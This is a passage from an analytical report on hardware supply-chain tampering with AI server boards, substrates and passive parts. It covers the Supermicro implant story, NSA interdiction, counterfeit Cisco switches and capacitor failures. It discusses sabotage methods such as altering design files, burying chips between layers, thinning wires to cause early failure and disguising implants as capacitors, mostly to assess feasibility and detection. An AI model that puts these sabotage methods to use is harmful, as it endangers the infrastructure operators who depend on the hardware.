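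In the version that Mehta and colleagues retell, Supermicro hired extra subcontractors when orders backed up. People who claimed to represent Supermicro or the government then used requests, bribes or threats to get plant managers to change the boards. The added chips looked like ordinary signal conditioning couplers, but they connected to the BMC and could contact outside computers to fetch more code. The alleged tampering therefore happened when components were mounted on the boards. Amazon's security team also supposedly found thinner chips inside the fibreglass of some boards in Beijing, which a fabricator would have had to embed while making the bare board.

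In theory this meets most of the six conditions, but delivery is the weak point. River Loop Security (2018), a firm that inspects hardware for tampering, found from Supermicro's public disclosures that in 2016 Supermicro sold about 600 server board products and had about 800 customers, mainly distributors. A subcontractor would therefore have had trouble telling which boards were going to Apple.

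Supermicro did its final assembly in San Jose, the Netherlands and Taiwan. If the story were true, final assembly outside China would have failed to stop tampering at an earlier stage.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the main claims in terms that left them little room to backtrack, as Krebs (2018) noted at the time. Supermicro (2021) quotes officials who supported the denials. The secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence both said they had seen no evidence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic surveillance, said it was "befuddled". Supermicro chose quotations that helped its case, but the officials made these statements on the record. Joe Fitzpatrick, one of the few sources Bloomberg named, also expressed doubts about the article.

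Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, writes that the new article gave more detail about alleged counterintelligence investigations into Supermicro and presented the 2018 story as part of something larger. The new article did not develop the earlier claims about Apple and Amazon, and it relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. The NSA told Bloomberg it could not confirm that the incident had occurred. Supermicro said neither the government nor any customer had contacted it about such investigations. Bloomberg has never retracted the 2018 story.

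The lack of a specimen is the biggest problem for Bloomberg's story. Michael Riley, one of its two reporters, said the day after publication that physical evidence existed and that more would be hard to suppress. Gruber (2021), a technology blogger, agreed that such evidence would have been nearly impossible to suppress "if the story were true". Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, had already argued that if someone had put malicious chips on many motherboards, a photograph of one would have appeared.

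River Loop's engineers took Supermicro boards apart to look for the chips. They traced the wiring by hand because they had no circuit diagrams, X-rayed some areas for buried parts, and compared the contents of the memory chips with archived firmware. They found no suspicious chips, but warned that one clean board doesn't prove that the next ten thousand from the same line are clean, so this is only modest evidence against the story.

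Bloomberg's account is probably wrong, at least about Apple and Amazon, but the method it describes is more plausible. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, dismissed the article but told The Intercept that the attack as described would have worked.

Some academic papers nevertheless treat the alleged attack as fact. Mehta and colleagues, writing in an engineering journal in 2020, caption a picture as the microchip that "infiltrated almost 30 U.S. companies" and say the government had conclusive evidence. They mention the denials only after telling the story, and say the NSA declined to comment. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, cite 13 papers on detecting tampering that use the story as motivation, and conclude that Bloomberg gave too little technical detail for anyone to analyse the implant.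 Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., the news service's parent company, and Mark Tehranipoor co-wrote both papers. None of these papers adds evidence that the attack happened.

### What the laboratory demonstrations proved

Bloomberg's story prompted researchers to check whether a small added device could take over a machine. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, proposed replacing a small part on the link between a BMC and its firmware memory with an active device that would alter the firmware as the BMC read it. The memory would stay unchanged, so an inspector who read out its contents would find nothing wrong. Hudson demonstrated this kind of alteration with a prototype built on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can configure.

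Monta Elkins took a simpler approach, attaching a tiny, inexpensive microcontroller to a service port inside a commercial network device, where it imitated an administrator. According to Harrison and colleagues, the microcontroller could reset passwords and change the firewall settings to let an attacker in from outside.

These demonstrations show that two of the six conditions, position and the ability to act, can be met, and Elkins's suggests that acting doesn't require a state's resources. They leave the other conditions open, since neither researcher had to get a device past a factory's inspectors, steer it to a chosen customer or get data out of a well-monitored data centre. Both changed finished equipment they already had, which is closer to interdiction than to seeding in a factory.

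Hudson's and Elkins's attacks also relied on weakly protected machines. Hudson's needs a BMC that doesn't verify its firmware, and Elkins's needs a service port that doesn't authenticate the devices connected to it. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty board attacks and found that sound design would stop most of them.

In a 2019 talk at a Microsoft security conference, Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer with long experience of electronics manufacturing, described several ways to compromise hardware and the difficulties of each, according to Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks*. Huang thought the Bloomberg story failed Occam's razor, partly because an attacker that capable had no reason to use implants that people could recognise as such.

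Huang's objection makes the Supermicro story less likely, but it also makes the absence of discovered implants less reassuring. If a good implant looks exactly like a normal part, inspectors could miss it. Huang also pointed out that careful checks at the factory do not protect a product on its way to the customer.

### Counterfeit Cisco switches

Most people who tamper with hardware do it for money, usually by passing off fake or recycled parts as new. In 2020 the Finnish security firm F-Secure published a study of two counterfeit Cisco network switches. The owner had noticed a problem only when a software update stopped the switches from working.

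The counterfeiters copied Cisco's hardware closely and added circuitry to bypass the check meant to keep Cisco's software from running on fakes. F-Secure looked for a backdoor, found none, and concluded that the makers only wanted to sell switches.

The counterfeiters built the whole product, so they made the change during manufacture, and the switches then reached the buyer through ordinary sales. The case is good evidence that an unauthorised circuit can get into a customer's network and work there unnoticed for some time. But a counterfeiter can sell to anyone and has no data to collect, so the case doesn't test the two hardest tasks for a spy in a factory, which are reaching a particular target and getting data out.

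Counterfeit parts can also get close to sensitive buyers. Mehta and colleagues describe the 2010 conviction of Ehab Ashoor for buying counterfeit Cisco parts meant for Marine Corps networks in Iraq. They call the parts malicious but describe nothing wrong with them beyond the forgery.

### Interdiction and other state operations

The best evidence that governments tamper with computer hardware concerns the United States. According to a June 2010 article from an internal NSA news site, quoted by The Intercept, the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to its targets. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repacked it and sent it on. A beacon contacts its operator over a network, which gives the agency a way to collect data. The article called these operations some of the agency's hacking unit's most productive.

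In this case, the machines were altered during shipping. Interdiction almost automatically meets the delivery condition, and it happens after the factory's tests. It also limits how many altered machines someone might find.

Harrison and colleagues describe a leaked American catalogue of implants available to the agency, including ones for motherboards, USB ports and Ethernet sockets. Agents installed some of these by intercepting equipment in transit. Hobbyists later built working versions of several of the implants.

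Some of this work happened outside the United States. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) reports that leaked documents suggested clandestine agents might intercept and alter equipment in the field. The same documents list Beijing, South Korea and Germany as places where the NSA had stationed personnel from the programme involved.

Other governments have gained access to equipment through its seller. According to the leaked documents, France's foreign intelligence service supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything they processed. The American source for this had only indirect access, and the documents don't describe what the French had changed. Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up front companies by 2005 to get access to computer components.

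Israel carried out the clearest known case of seeding, though not in servers. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded across Lebanon. Israeli intelligence had explosive put into the batteries during manufacture and sold the pagers to Hezbollah through front companies, which got the altered devices to the intended users. A radio message, sent to the pagers as an ordinary page would be, set off the explosive.

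The Israeli operation shows that a state can meet all six conditions at the manufacturing stage when it also controls the sale. A Chinese board factory that supplies a standard part through several intermediaries is in a much weaker position to do so. A factory that makes a custom management module for a known cloud company is closer to the Israeli case, though its customer designs the module and can check the finished product.

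### The warnings and the Chinese reply

American warnings about Chinese boards have become more frequent since 2024. Al Shaffer, a former deputy under secretary of defense, told EE Times that year that Chinese boards in American military systems and power grids probably gave China kill switches and other backdoors that it could use in a war. *Ex-DoD Official Says Chinese-Made PCBs Plague U.S. Systems* (Patterson, 2024) quotes his reasoning that an adversary could control the grid if a board contains a remotely triggered switch. His argument includes no example of such a board.

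Two years later, Shaffer told CNBC that circuit boards were the "easiest place to disrupt an electronics chain", because an attacker could hide things in their layers. Mike Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of war for industrial base policy, said that chips, substrates and boards all gave a malicious actor ways to attack. In the worst case, he said, a compromised board could make a missile malfunction in flight. The article, which Read reprinted, does not report any case of a tampered board.

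*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the security firm Gladstone AI, gives a similar warning about what might happen. It says that a national AI project that used existing supply chains would risk putting Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centres.

One widely repeated remark about backdoors does seem to refer to real discoveries, but the original sentence is only about energy equipment. *Build AI in America* (2025), a report by the AI company Anthropic on electricity and permits for data centres, says that people have periodically identified backdoors in "energy components produced in China". The passage is about transformers, circuit breakers and other grid equipment. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* attributes a much broader finding to Anthropic, that "Chinese products in the AI supply chain" have periodically contained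 backdoors.

Anthropic's footnote gives a single example, a Reuters report from May 2025 on solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. It named no manufacturer and could not say how many units the experts had examined. The devices might be backdoors or maintenance features that the manufacturer failed to list. The finding concerns the equipment that powers a data centre, so it gives some reason to check Chinese power electronics carefully but no evidence about circuit boards in AI servers.

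*¿Qué denota el temor de EE. UU. a las placas de circuito* (2026), a Spanish-language commentary published on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn two days after the CNBC article, says that no evidence at all supports Cadenazzi's claim. It asks why an official who knew of such a serious danger would announce it publicly instead of dealing with it discreetly. The commentary attributes the warnings to fear of competition and compares them to American measures against Huawei and Chinese electric cars. *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who made much the same complaint about new American limits on Chinese components in July.

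The commentary is right on the narrow point that neither Shaffer nor Cadenazzi has publicly produced a tampered board. The American board makers who repeat such warnings also want subsidies that Congress is considering. The question about publicity is less persuasive, because the Pentagon is moving most of its purchases to American board factories and has to explain why. Officials might also know of classified cases, but people without access to that information can't tell whether an official is keeping a secret or speculating.

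In 2018, China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that supply chain safety was a common concern and that China "is also a victim". Mehta and colleagues read this as an admission that the Supermicro story was plausible, but the statement only weakly supports that reading. The leaked documents on American operations do give some support to the claim that China is a victim.

### What the missing cases can tell us

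No public evidence confirms that a Chinese factory has added spying hardware to a server board. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have been likely to find such a board and report it publicly.

In 2009 American intelligence agencies judged that China was "probably" carrying out supply chain operations. They said that they lacked the access and technology for "reliable detection of such operations", and that victims and investigators were unwilling to report incidents. The judgement about China is now 17 years old and rested on what the agencies themselves called limited information.

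Tampering is harder to keep secret when more boards are altered. Suppose, for illustration, that each altered board has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year that someone finds the change and publishes it. The chance that nobody does so for *n* boards over *t* years is 0.999 to the power *n* × *t*. Over the eight years since Bloomberg's story, the chance of the tampering staying secret would be 92% for ten altered boards, 45% for a hundred, and about 0.03% for a thousand.

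The real odds are unknown, and discoveries aren't independent, since anyone who found one bad board would start looking for others. A cloud company or an intelligence agency might also keep a discovery quiet. But eight years of silence should still be strong evidence against large-scale tampering with servers and weak evidence against tampering with a handful of targeted machines. Hudson similarly told The Intercept that there are few known cases either because the industry is bad at detecting firmware attacks and implants or because attackers use them only in very selective operations.

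Finding no tampering is weaker evidence against sabotage than against spying. A spying implant eventually has to send data out, which a network monitor may notice. An unused kill switch sends nothing, so only a physical inspection or a careful review of the firmware would reveal it.

Attackers may also have had little need to add hardware, because there are easier and less conspicuous ways to put a backdoor in network equipment, as Schneier pointed out in 2018. The leaked American documents appear to describe malicious BIOS firmware from China's military, and in 2018 the security firm ESET reported that Russian hackers had used software to install malware in the motherboard firmware of computers in Europe, without access to a factory. As operators close off such routes, tampering with hardware could become more attractive.

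The lack of confirmed tampering cases also mostly concerns ordinary servers. The high-density boards in today's AI racks are much newer, and few people outside the companies that build and run those racks have been able to take one apart.

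## Tampering with bare boards and chip substrates

A board fabricator works with copper, glass cloth and resin. It could add a wire that isn't in the design, change a wire's dimensions or insulation, seal a part between two layers, or build the board to wear out early. It has no firmware to alter, because the memory chips arrive later. It also has little to gain from soldering an extra chip to the surface, because the next factory expects bare copper there.

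None of these changes has any effect until the server is running. A bare board has no power source or logic, and copper on its own can only carry, block or distort signals from other companies' chips.

### Where an attacker can get at the design

In *The Threat of Malicious Circuit-Board Alteration* (2021), Samuel Russ, an engineer at the University of South Alabama, sorts board attacks by the point at which the attacker gets in. He and Jacob Gatlin had written about a similar subject in the magazine IEEE Spectrum a year earlier.

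| Point of attack | What the attacker alters | What the attacker can see | Within a fabricator's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schematic | The circuit diagram | Every part and what each wire is for | No |
| Layout | The drawing of the board in the design software | Signal names, part identities and positions | Not normally |
| Design file | The files exported for manufacture | Shapes of copper and positions of holes | Yes |
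| Rework | A finished board, by hand | The mounted parts | No |

Altering the design files is the natural way for a fabricator to tamper with a board, but a hacker could do it too. Russ notes that the files almost always leave the design company, and that company's network then no longer protects them. A hacker could therefore alter a board by changing the files on their way to an honest factory in Ohio.

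Russ demonstrated the idea on a student satellite board with 293 components on a 10-centimetre square. Russ used ordinary commercial software to edit the manufacturing files, adding a position for a processor 1.8 millimetres across, connected to a slow data line. An empty position would not look odd, because most boards have some left over from debugging or from other versions of the product, according to BINUS University's reprint of the Spectrum article *Three Ways to Hack a Printed Circuit Board*.

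Someone still has to fit the processor. Russ thinks two or three skilled people could carry out a whole attack for little more than the price of the boards, but one of them would have to work where parts are mounted on the boards. A fabricator acting alone can only prepare a place for a surface implant. That protection disappears when one company both makes the boards and mounts the parts, as some companies do. Shennan Circuits, for example, makes boards and substrates and also mounts parts.

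Board factories often get more than a board's geometry. Russ says that design files contain only geometry, with no signal names, although an experienced designer could work out the basics of a circuit from them. But *PCB-Level Trojan Insertion System* (Bhunia, 2022), a report for the US Air Force, lists the files that a common design program produces for the board factory and the assembler, including a connection list for electrical testing. This list records which contacts the copper should join, often under the designer's signal names.

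Fabricators also have legitimate reasons to edit a customer's design files. Their engineers widen wires to allow for etching, add copper to even out the plating and adjust wire widths to meet an electrical target. The finished copper therefore never matches the customer's files exactly, and a customer who found a small difference would have to determine whether it was one of these adjustments.

### Altered wiring

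One engineer who prepares a board's files could change its wiring, but the change can only connect or disconnect points that already exist. It becomes useful when a chip acts on the voltage at one of its pins without checking it. Harrison and colleagues describe such a flaw in Microsoft's original Xbox games console. Grounding a single processor pin made the machine start from memory that its owner could rewrite, instead of from its secret start-up code. The hackers still had to put their own program in that memory. A fabricator that copied this method would need an accomplice with access to the firmware and a chip whose designer had made a similar mistake.

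A fabricator could also move two wires closer together so that a signal on one disturbs the other. Harrison and colleagues review a simulation in which doubling a wire's width and running it beside another for some distance produced a few volts of interference. That work did not develop the interference into a full attack. If the disturbed wire carries data, a good integrity check would catch the corruption, but a simple reset or control line has no such check.

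The fastest links in an AI server leave almost no room for tampering. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the links between GPUs send about 200 gigabits a second over each pair of wires, at two bits per symbol. Each symbol lasts about 10 picoseconds, and the signal moves roughly 1.7 millimetres through the board in that time. If someone adds a dead-end branch to one of these wires, the signal runs down the branch, reflects off the end and comes back. When the branch is a quarter of a wavelength long, the reflection returns half a cycle late and cancels the original. At 50 gigahertz, near the top of the band the link needs, a quarter of a wavelength is about 0.8 millimetres. Fabricators drill out the unused ends of plated holes on these boards to prevent such reflections.

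An eavesdropper would have trouble tapping the links that carry model weights between GPUs. The management wiring runs thousands of times slower, so an extra branch on it would have no visible effect.

The fabricator usually tests its own bare boards, checking each connection against the list. If it altered the wiring, it could alter the list to match. The factory that mounts the parts then runs its own tests with its own data, which would probably detect a missing connection but might not detect an extra one between two rarely used points.

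### Altered dimensions and materials

In most servers, a spy would gain nothing by changing the width of a wire, the thickness of the insulation or the grade of laminate. Harrison and colleagues cite one proposal for spying with a similar change, in which moved wiring disturbs a radio transmitter's oscillator and adds a hidden message to its ordinary signal. This method has no obvious use in AI servers because they communicate over cables.

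Substituting materials is a more natural form of fraud, since a cheaper grade of laminate would save the fabricator money on every board. The poorer laminate would absorb more of the signal, causing more errors on the links. Modern links correct or resend damaged data, so the customer might at first notice only a slower machine.

A saboteur could do the same thing on purpose, but the result is hard to control. Designers specify how much signal each link may lose, and server builders run the links at full speed before shipment. A large change would make the server fail that test, while a small one would use up some of the link's margin and might never cause a problem.

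### A component buried between the layers

Burying a chip in the board is the only way a fabricator can add logic without the assembler's help. AT&S and others already sell boards with embedded components, and manufacturers can grind a chip thinner than a typical insulating layer. Once the server is on, the board's copper could power the chip.

Hiding a chip inside a board that somebody else designed is harder. The fabricator would have to find space in crowded inner layers, connect the chip to power and a useful signal, and press and drill the board without damaging the chip. Several employees would probably have to know. Bhunia says that burying parts this way "currently requires manual intervention of the fabrication process", which suggests small batches rather than a whole production run. The unconfirmed Supermicro story, as Mehta and colleagues retell it, included chips hidden inside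 the board.

Researchers have measured the electrical effects of added circuits, though not of buried ones. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (Hoque, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes software that adds Trojans, or hidden malicious circuits, to board designs, creating a common set of altered boards for comparing detection methods. Each Trojan has a trigger, which activates on a rare combination of signals, and a payload, which then corrupts or leaks another signal. Five triggers and three payloads gave fifteen combinations, and inserting each into ten open-source designs produced 150 altered boards, which existed only as designs. Bhunia's later report describes 500 altered boards.

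The team manufactured only one board, a purpose-built sample with five of the circuits and two simple microcontrollers to drive them. They measured the current the whole board drew, first with a given circuit idle and then with it switching on and off rapidly. The largest increase was 3.5%. Hoque and colleagues concluded that nobody would notice a change that small without a clean board for comparison.

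This is weaker evidence about fabricators than it may look. The measurement compares an active circuit with the same circuit at rest, so it does not show how an altered board differs from a clean one. The circuits were on the surface, and the scenario assumed a dishonest designer, which leaves the customer with no trusted design to check against. Hoque and colleagues say a dishonest fabricator is in a worse position, because the designer can compare the board with the original design. They left wiring-only changes for later work.

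The percentage does not carry over to an AI server either. On a Strata board, 3.5% of the power would be 168 watts, far more than a handful of transistors would use. The same circuit would be hard to find by measuring total current, because its draw would be lost in the normal variation in power. The open-source designs were also much simpler, with two to twelve layers, compared with at least 24 in the Rubin generation's large boards. More layers give an inspector more to examine, but an attacker also has more wiring to disturb.

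Bhunia's team also showed what an added circuit can do once it has power and a connection. They wired a separate programmable board to commercial computer boards and tried to freeze the machine, change its fan speed and leak audio or network data. The programmable board sat in plain view outside the target, so these trials did not test whether such a circuit could be hidden.

Encryption would defeat many buried taps. Harrison and colleagues point out that a device on an encrypted and authenticated line, whatever its size or location, can neither read the data nor change it unnoticed. A buried chip would therefore need an unprotected line, and the most useful one to an attacker is the link between the BMC and its firmware memory. If secure boot works properly, a chip there could probably do little more than stop the machine from starting.

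### Deliberate early failure

A fabricator can make a board fail early without adding anything to it. Thin plating in the drilled holes cracks as the board heats and cools, and badly cured resin lets the layers separate. Both are ordinary manufacturing faults, so a saboteur could claim they were accidental.

Harrison and colleagues discuss proposals to thin a wire so that it overheats or eventually breaks. One of these relies on electromigration, the slow movement of metal atoms under a heavy current, and its proponents suggest that the break would come at a roughly predictable time. The usual model, Black's equation, gives the expected life as

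life ∝ (1 / J²) × e^(E / kT)

where J is the current divided by the wire's cross-section, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy barrier, about 0.9 electronvolts for copper in chips. Halving the cross-section doubles J and cuts the expected life to a quarter. But warming the wire from 70 to 80 °C also cuts it by more than half. The date of failure would depend on how hard the customer worked the machine and how well the cooling performed, neither of which the fabricator knows.

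There is also reason to doubt that electromigration would cause the failure. Board wiring normally carries far less current for its size than the wiring inside a chip, so a fabricator would have to thin it drastically for electromigration to destroy it. The thinned wire might well overheat first, possibly during the builder's load test.

Randomly timed failures can still be expensive, especially in AI clusters, where one training job may use thousands of GPUs in step and one bad board can interrupt the others. As an illustration with invented rates, if 2% of the boards failed each year in a cluster of 10,000 Strata boards (20,000 GPUs), one would fail about every 44 hours. If tampering raised the rate to 5%, one would fail every 17 or 18 hours. A modest decline in quality could therefore slow a large project without any single major failure.

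### Which boards reach a known buyer

Whether a manufacturer can direct a tampered board to a chosen victim depends more on which board it makes than on the type of change. It can target a cloud company if it makes that company's own management module, but it cannot single out a victim if it makes a standard Nvidia processor board.

Each compute tray has one management module, so a buyer of 1,000 Rubin racks would receive 18,000 of them. This plainer board is a better target for a spy than the boards with the most layers, which attract the most attention in discussions of Chinese supply. The network module that carries the BMC deserves the same suspicion if a buyer orders a custom version.

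The table applies the six conditions from the previous section to a fabricator working alone. The ratings are judgements and assume a server without secure boot.

| Condition | Altered wiring | Altered dimensions or materials | Buried component | Early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and time | Good; one engineer may be enough | Good | Fair; special work by several people | Good |
| Position | Good | Good | Good, if there is space | Good |
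| Ability to act | Poor for spying; fair for sabotage | Sabotage only | Good | Sabotage only |
| Survival through testing | Fair | Fair if the change is small | Uncertain; no public trial | Fair |
| Delivery to a chosen victim | Poor for standard boards; good for custom ones | Same | Same | Same |
| Collection or trigger | Poor without an accomplice | Poor; no control over timing | Fair, through the BMC | Poor; timing very approximate |

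### Chip substrates

A substrate maker also works with copper and insulation, but on a much finer scale. Wires are roughly 50 micrometres wide on a dense circuit board and nearer 10 on an advanced substrate. The chip company or its packaging partner designs the substrate and sends the maker an image of each layer and a list of connections. The maker does not receive the chip's design, so it may know where a signal leaves the chip but not what the circuits behind it do.

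Nearly everything that enters or leaves the package crosses the substrate, within a millimetre or two of the silicon. In Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, traffic between the processor and its high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model weights while the GPU is working, runs instead through the interposer, a more finely wired silicon layer between the chips and the substrate. Nvidia's packaging partner TSMC makes the interposer, and the substrate factory never handles it. A tap in the substrate would therefore mostly capture traffic on the same external links as a tap in the main board.

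Writers use "substrate" for several things, which makes this distinction easy to miss. *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (2026), a survey of packaging methods, covers glass, ceramics and silicon interposers under the same heading. Most of the security research is about interposers.

Williams, Sinanoglu and Knechtel (2026) warn in *2.5D Root of Trust* that when a package combines chips from several suppliers, the wiring between them may also come from an untrusted supplier. It could expose the chips to eavesdropping or false messages. Board designers tend to treat everything inside a chip package as safe and encrypt data only when it leaves. If two chips in a package exchange unencrypted data through the substrate, this defence does not protect the data from the substrate's maker.

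There is little evidence that anyone could exploit this. Aslam Khan of the University of Florida and co-authors list ways in which a dishonest factory could weaken an interposer or change its wiring pattern, but their analysis covers only what might happen. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) finds that most earlier work on such packages is likewise limited to threat analysis, architecture, probing or defence. It studies side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns data from physical effects such as tiny changes in voltage, and which do not require altering the substrate.

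The closest thing to a demonstration of such tampering is research on detecting it. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) tested a programmable chip made of several pieces of silicon on a shared interposer. Circuits on one piece drew current at chosen frequencies while sensors beside them recorded how the shared power supply responded. A physical change elsewhere in the package alters that response, and the paper reports detecting both malicious circuits and interposer tampering. The experiment did not involve a GPU or the resin-based type of substrate that Ibiden makes, and no published attack on such a substrate seems to exist.

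A substrate maker has less control over testing than a board fabricator does. It checks its own product for broken and unwanted connections, but the packaging company then attaches silicon worth far more than the substrate and tests the finished package at operating speed, often under heat. Those tests would expose most changes that affect normal operation, but a dormant addition could pass because the tests check for expected behaviour.

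A Chinese attack on substrates is also less likely because those for AI GPUs come mainly from Japan. But Yoon and Asadizanjani (2023) note in *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* that most of the contractors that package and test chips are outside the United States, and moving the final assembly of servers does not change that.

### Spying and sabotage

A bare-board factory acting alone is a poor place to tamper with a server for spying. Its one realistic option is to bury a chip in a custom management or network board for a buyer whose BMC does not check its firmware. A state might attempt that against a very valuable target. The danger is considerably greater if the same company or government also controls the mounting of components, because the fabricator then only has to prepare the copper wiring and someone else can add the logic chips. Substrates are an even worse choice for a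 Chinese spy, because they offer little that the main board does not, and tampering with them would usually require recruiting insiders in another country.

Sabotage is more practical. A fabricator could shorten the life of its boards with no added parts and little specialist knowledge, and would have a good chance of passing the result off as poor workmanship. It could not easily make specific machines fail on a chosen day, because that would take a buried device with a trigger. The likely result is a run of expensive breakdowns, after which the fabricator would lose the customer. A weakened substrate could ruin a whole GPU package, so each failure would cost more, but substrates are tested more strictly and Chinese firms have little of that market.

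## Tampering with passive parts, connectors and power modules

Capacitors, resistors and inductors contain no logic, but some other small parts contain chips, such as the digital controller in a power module or the processor in the plug of some cables. Either kind of part takes up one line in a parts list, but an attacker could do much more with one that contains a chip.

Harrison and colleagues explain that two digital chips can check each other's identity with cryptographic keys, so a swapped chip would fail the check. Capacitors and other simple analog parts, including ordinary power regulators, can't be checked this way, and the processor has to run on whatever voltage reaches it.

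Ordinary parts can form a logic circuit if someone adds transistors. Hoque and colleagues designed hidden triggers from transistors, diodes, resistors and capacitors because these parts are common enough that they would attract little suspicion. In one design, a capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen signal appears, and the circuit acts once the charge passes a set level. Every part could be genuine, because the harm comes from how someone wired the parts together, which the capacitor's maker doesn't control.

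### Chips disguised as passive parts

An implant disguised as a capacitor is a chip, so an attacker has to replace the real capacitor with it.

The number of contacts limits what such a chip can do. Most capacitors on a server board sit between a supply voltage and ground, so a chip in that position would have power but no connection to a data line. A resistor in the middle of a data line has both contacts on that line, so a chip there could reach the data but would have to draw its power from the signal. Trammell Hudson's demonstration used such a position. Filters and couplers have four or more contacts, so they make a better disguise, which may be why the alleged Supermicro chips supposedly looked like couplers.

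Size is another limit. The processor in Samuel Russ's satellite-board test was 1.8 millimetres across, while many of the capacitors around a GPU measure 1 by 0.5 millimetres or less.

Even an attack that only disturbs the power supply needs logic circuitry if the timing matters. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), a study of drone flight controllers, assumes an implant that briefly shorts the supply at a chosen moment to cause a processor error. The implant is a separate small circuit board with its own microcontroller, and it needs protection from the voltage drop it causes. The attacker also has to buy an identical flight controller beforehand to work out the timing.

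### The path of one reel

Suppose a capacitor maker wanted to get a disguised chip into one company's servers. The maker typically seals about 10,000 small ceramic capacitors into a paper tape and winds the tape onto a reel. The reel goes to a regional warehouse, then to either a distributor or a large contract manufacturer. Distributors hold stock for many customers, and some cut the tape and rewind it in smaller quantities.

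The contract manufacturer stores the reel by part number and issues it to whichever production line needs that value next, whether that line is building AI servers or office routers. A placement machine puts the next capacitor from the tape in the next board position that requires one.

This suits an attacker badly, as a hypothetical example shows. If a Strata board used 200 capacitors of one type, a reel of 10,000 would supply 50 boards, enough for about one and a half Rubin racks. If only one of the 200 positions were useful, a single disguised chip on the reel would have a 1-in-200 chance of landing there. To be certain of filling that position on every board, the maker would have to replace all 10,000 capacitors, and 9,950 of the fakes would land in other positions, where they would have to work as ordinary capacitors.

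A distributor that rewinds tape knows which manufacturer ordered the reel, so it could target that factory but not a specific position on the board. Only the factory that mounts the parts could place a special part in one position and leave the rest of the board unchanged. The opportunity to tamper therefore lies mainly with that factory and its buyers, and a capacitor's country of origin is a poor indicator of who has it.

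Electrical testing is weakest where a disguised chip would be least useful. If a hundred capacitors are connected in parallel across a power supply, a tester can measure only their total. Removing one changes that total by 1%, while the capacitors' own values may vary by 10 or 20%. A fake could easily pass there, but it would not be connected to any data lines. A tester can often measure a resistor on a management line individually, so a chip disguised as one would need to imitate the correct resistance.

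### The capacitor failures of the early 2000s

A passive part can do damage by failing. In 2002, aluminium electrolytic capacitors, small cans containing a conducting liquid, began to break open on the motherboards of desktop computers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Leaking Capacitors Muck up Motherboards*, the board maker ABIT and the computer maker IBM acknowledged the problem, and repairers had also seen damaged boards from Micro-Star, ASUSTeK and Gigabyte. One repairer in Utah was receiving up to ten broken boards a day.

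The capacitors failed because of a faulty electrolyte, the liquid inside them. IEEE Spectrum's sources said that a scientist had stolen an electrolyte formula from an employer in Japan and used it at the Chinese branch of a Taiwanese company. An electrolyte maker in Taiwan then bought an incomplete version, and capacitors made with it produced hydrogen gas until they burst. Lien Yan, the company accused of buying the formula, denied this and blamed a smear campaign by Japanese competitors. Neither side suggested that anyone had meant to break computers.

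In *Identification of Missing or Insufficient Electrolyte Constituents in Failed Aluminum Electrolytic Capacitors*, Hillman and Helmold (2004) investigated failed capacitors at the request of one of the suppliers. They say that millions were made, for several capacitor brands, and that the parts went into several companies' products. They estimated that hundreds of thousands of machines might fail early. The liquid in the failed capacitors lacked compounds that normally protect the aluminium, and it was slightly alkaline, whereas the liquid in good Japanese capacitors was mildly acidic.

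These capacitors lasted long enough to leave the factory. Japanese manufacturers' tests indicated that they lasted half their rated 4,000 hours or less, but 2,000 hours is about 12 weeks of continuous running, far longer than a server builder's load test.

The parts were also hard to trace. Most of the leaking capacitors that American repairers removed were marked Tayeh, a name that no known capacitor maker used, and many others had no markings. Dennis Zogbi, the publisher of a trade magazine on passive parts, suspected that contract manufacturers had saved money by buying from suppliers their customers had not approved. If he was right, the bad parts got in through purchasing for the mounting stage, which is also the stage where a disguised chip would be most likely to get in.

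A separate run of failures soon afterwards involved capacitors from a reputable brand. Dell says a manufacturing problem at the Japanese supplier Nichicon affected its OptiPlex desktops from 2003 to 2005, as well as Hewlett-Packard and Apple. *Dell lowers earnings expectations* (2005) reports a charge of more than $300 million for servicing OptiPlex computers containing a supplier's part that did not meet specifications. Dell says it suspended use of the capacitors after discovering the problem, but eWeek's *Dell Under Fire Again over OptiPlex Failure Issue*, citing The New York Times, says the company went on using bad ones.

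These cases are the best evidence that substandard passive parts could work as sabotage. The parts passed the factories' tests, disabled a great many machines and cost one customer hundreds of millions of dollars. Doubt also remained about who was to blame.

But the failures were indiscriminate, and the bulging cans were easy to see once people knew to look. Suppliers also lost business. Lien Yan lost 30% of its orders, although it denied responsibility, and ABIT switched to Japanese capacitors. A Chinese capacitor maker that tried this deliberately would probably damage Chinese products as well, and could not choose when the failures began.

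The same fault is less of a danger beside a GPU, where most capacitors are ceramic and contain no liquid, although the rack's power supply units still use large electrolytic ones. Ceramic capacitors more often fail by cracking. If a crack disconnects one, the others in parallel usually compensate, but if it causes a short circuit, the whole supply to that chip may shut down.

### Power modules and their settings

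Here, "power modules" means the converters on the server's boards and the supply units in the rack's power shelves. The data centre's own power equipment includes the transformers, backup batteries and switchgear that feed the rack. It also includes the solar inverters in the 2025 Reuters report, which raise separate questions about the electricity supply.

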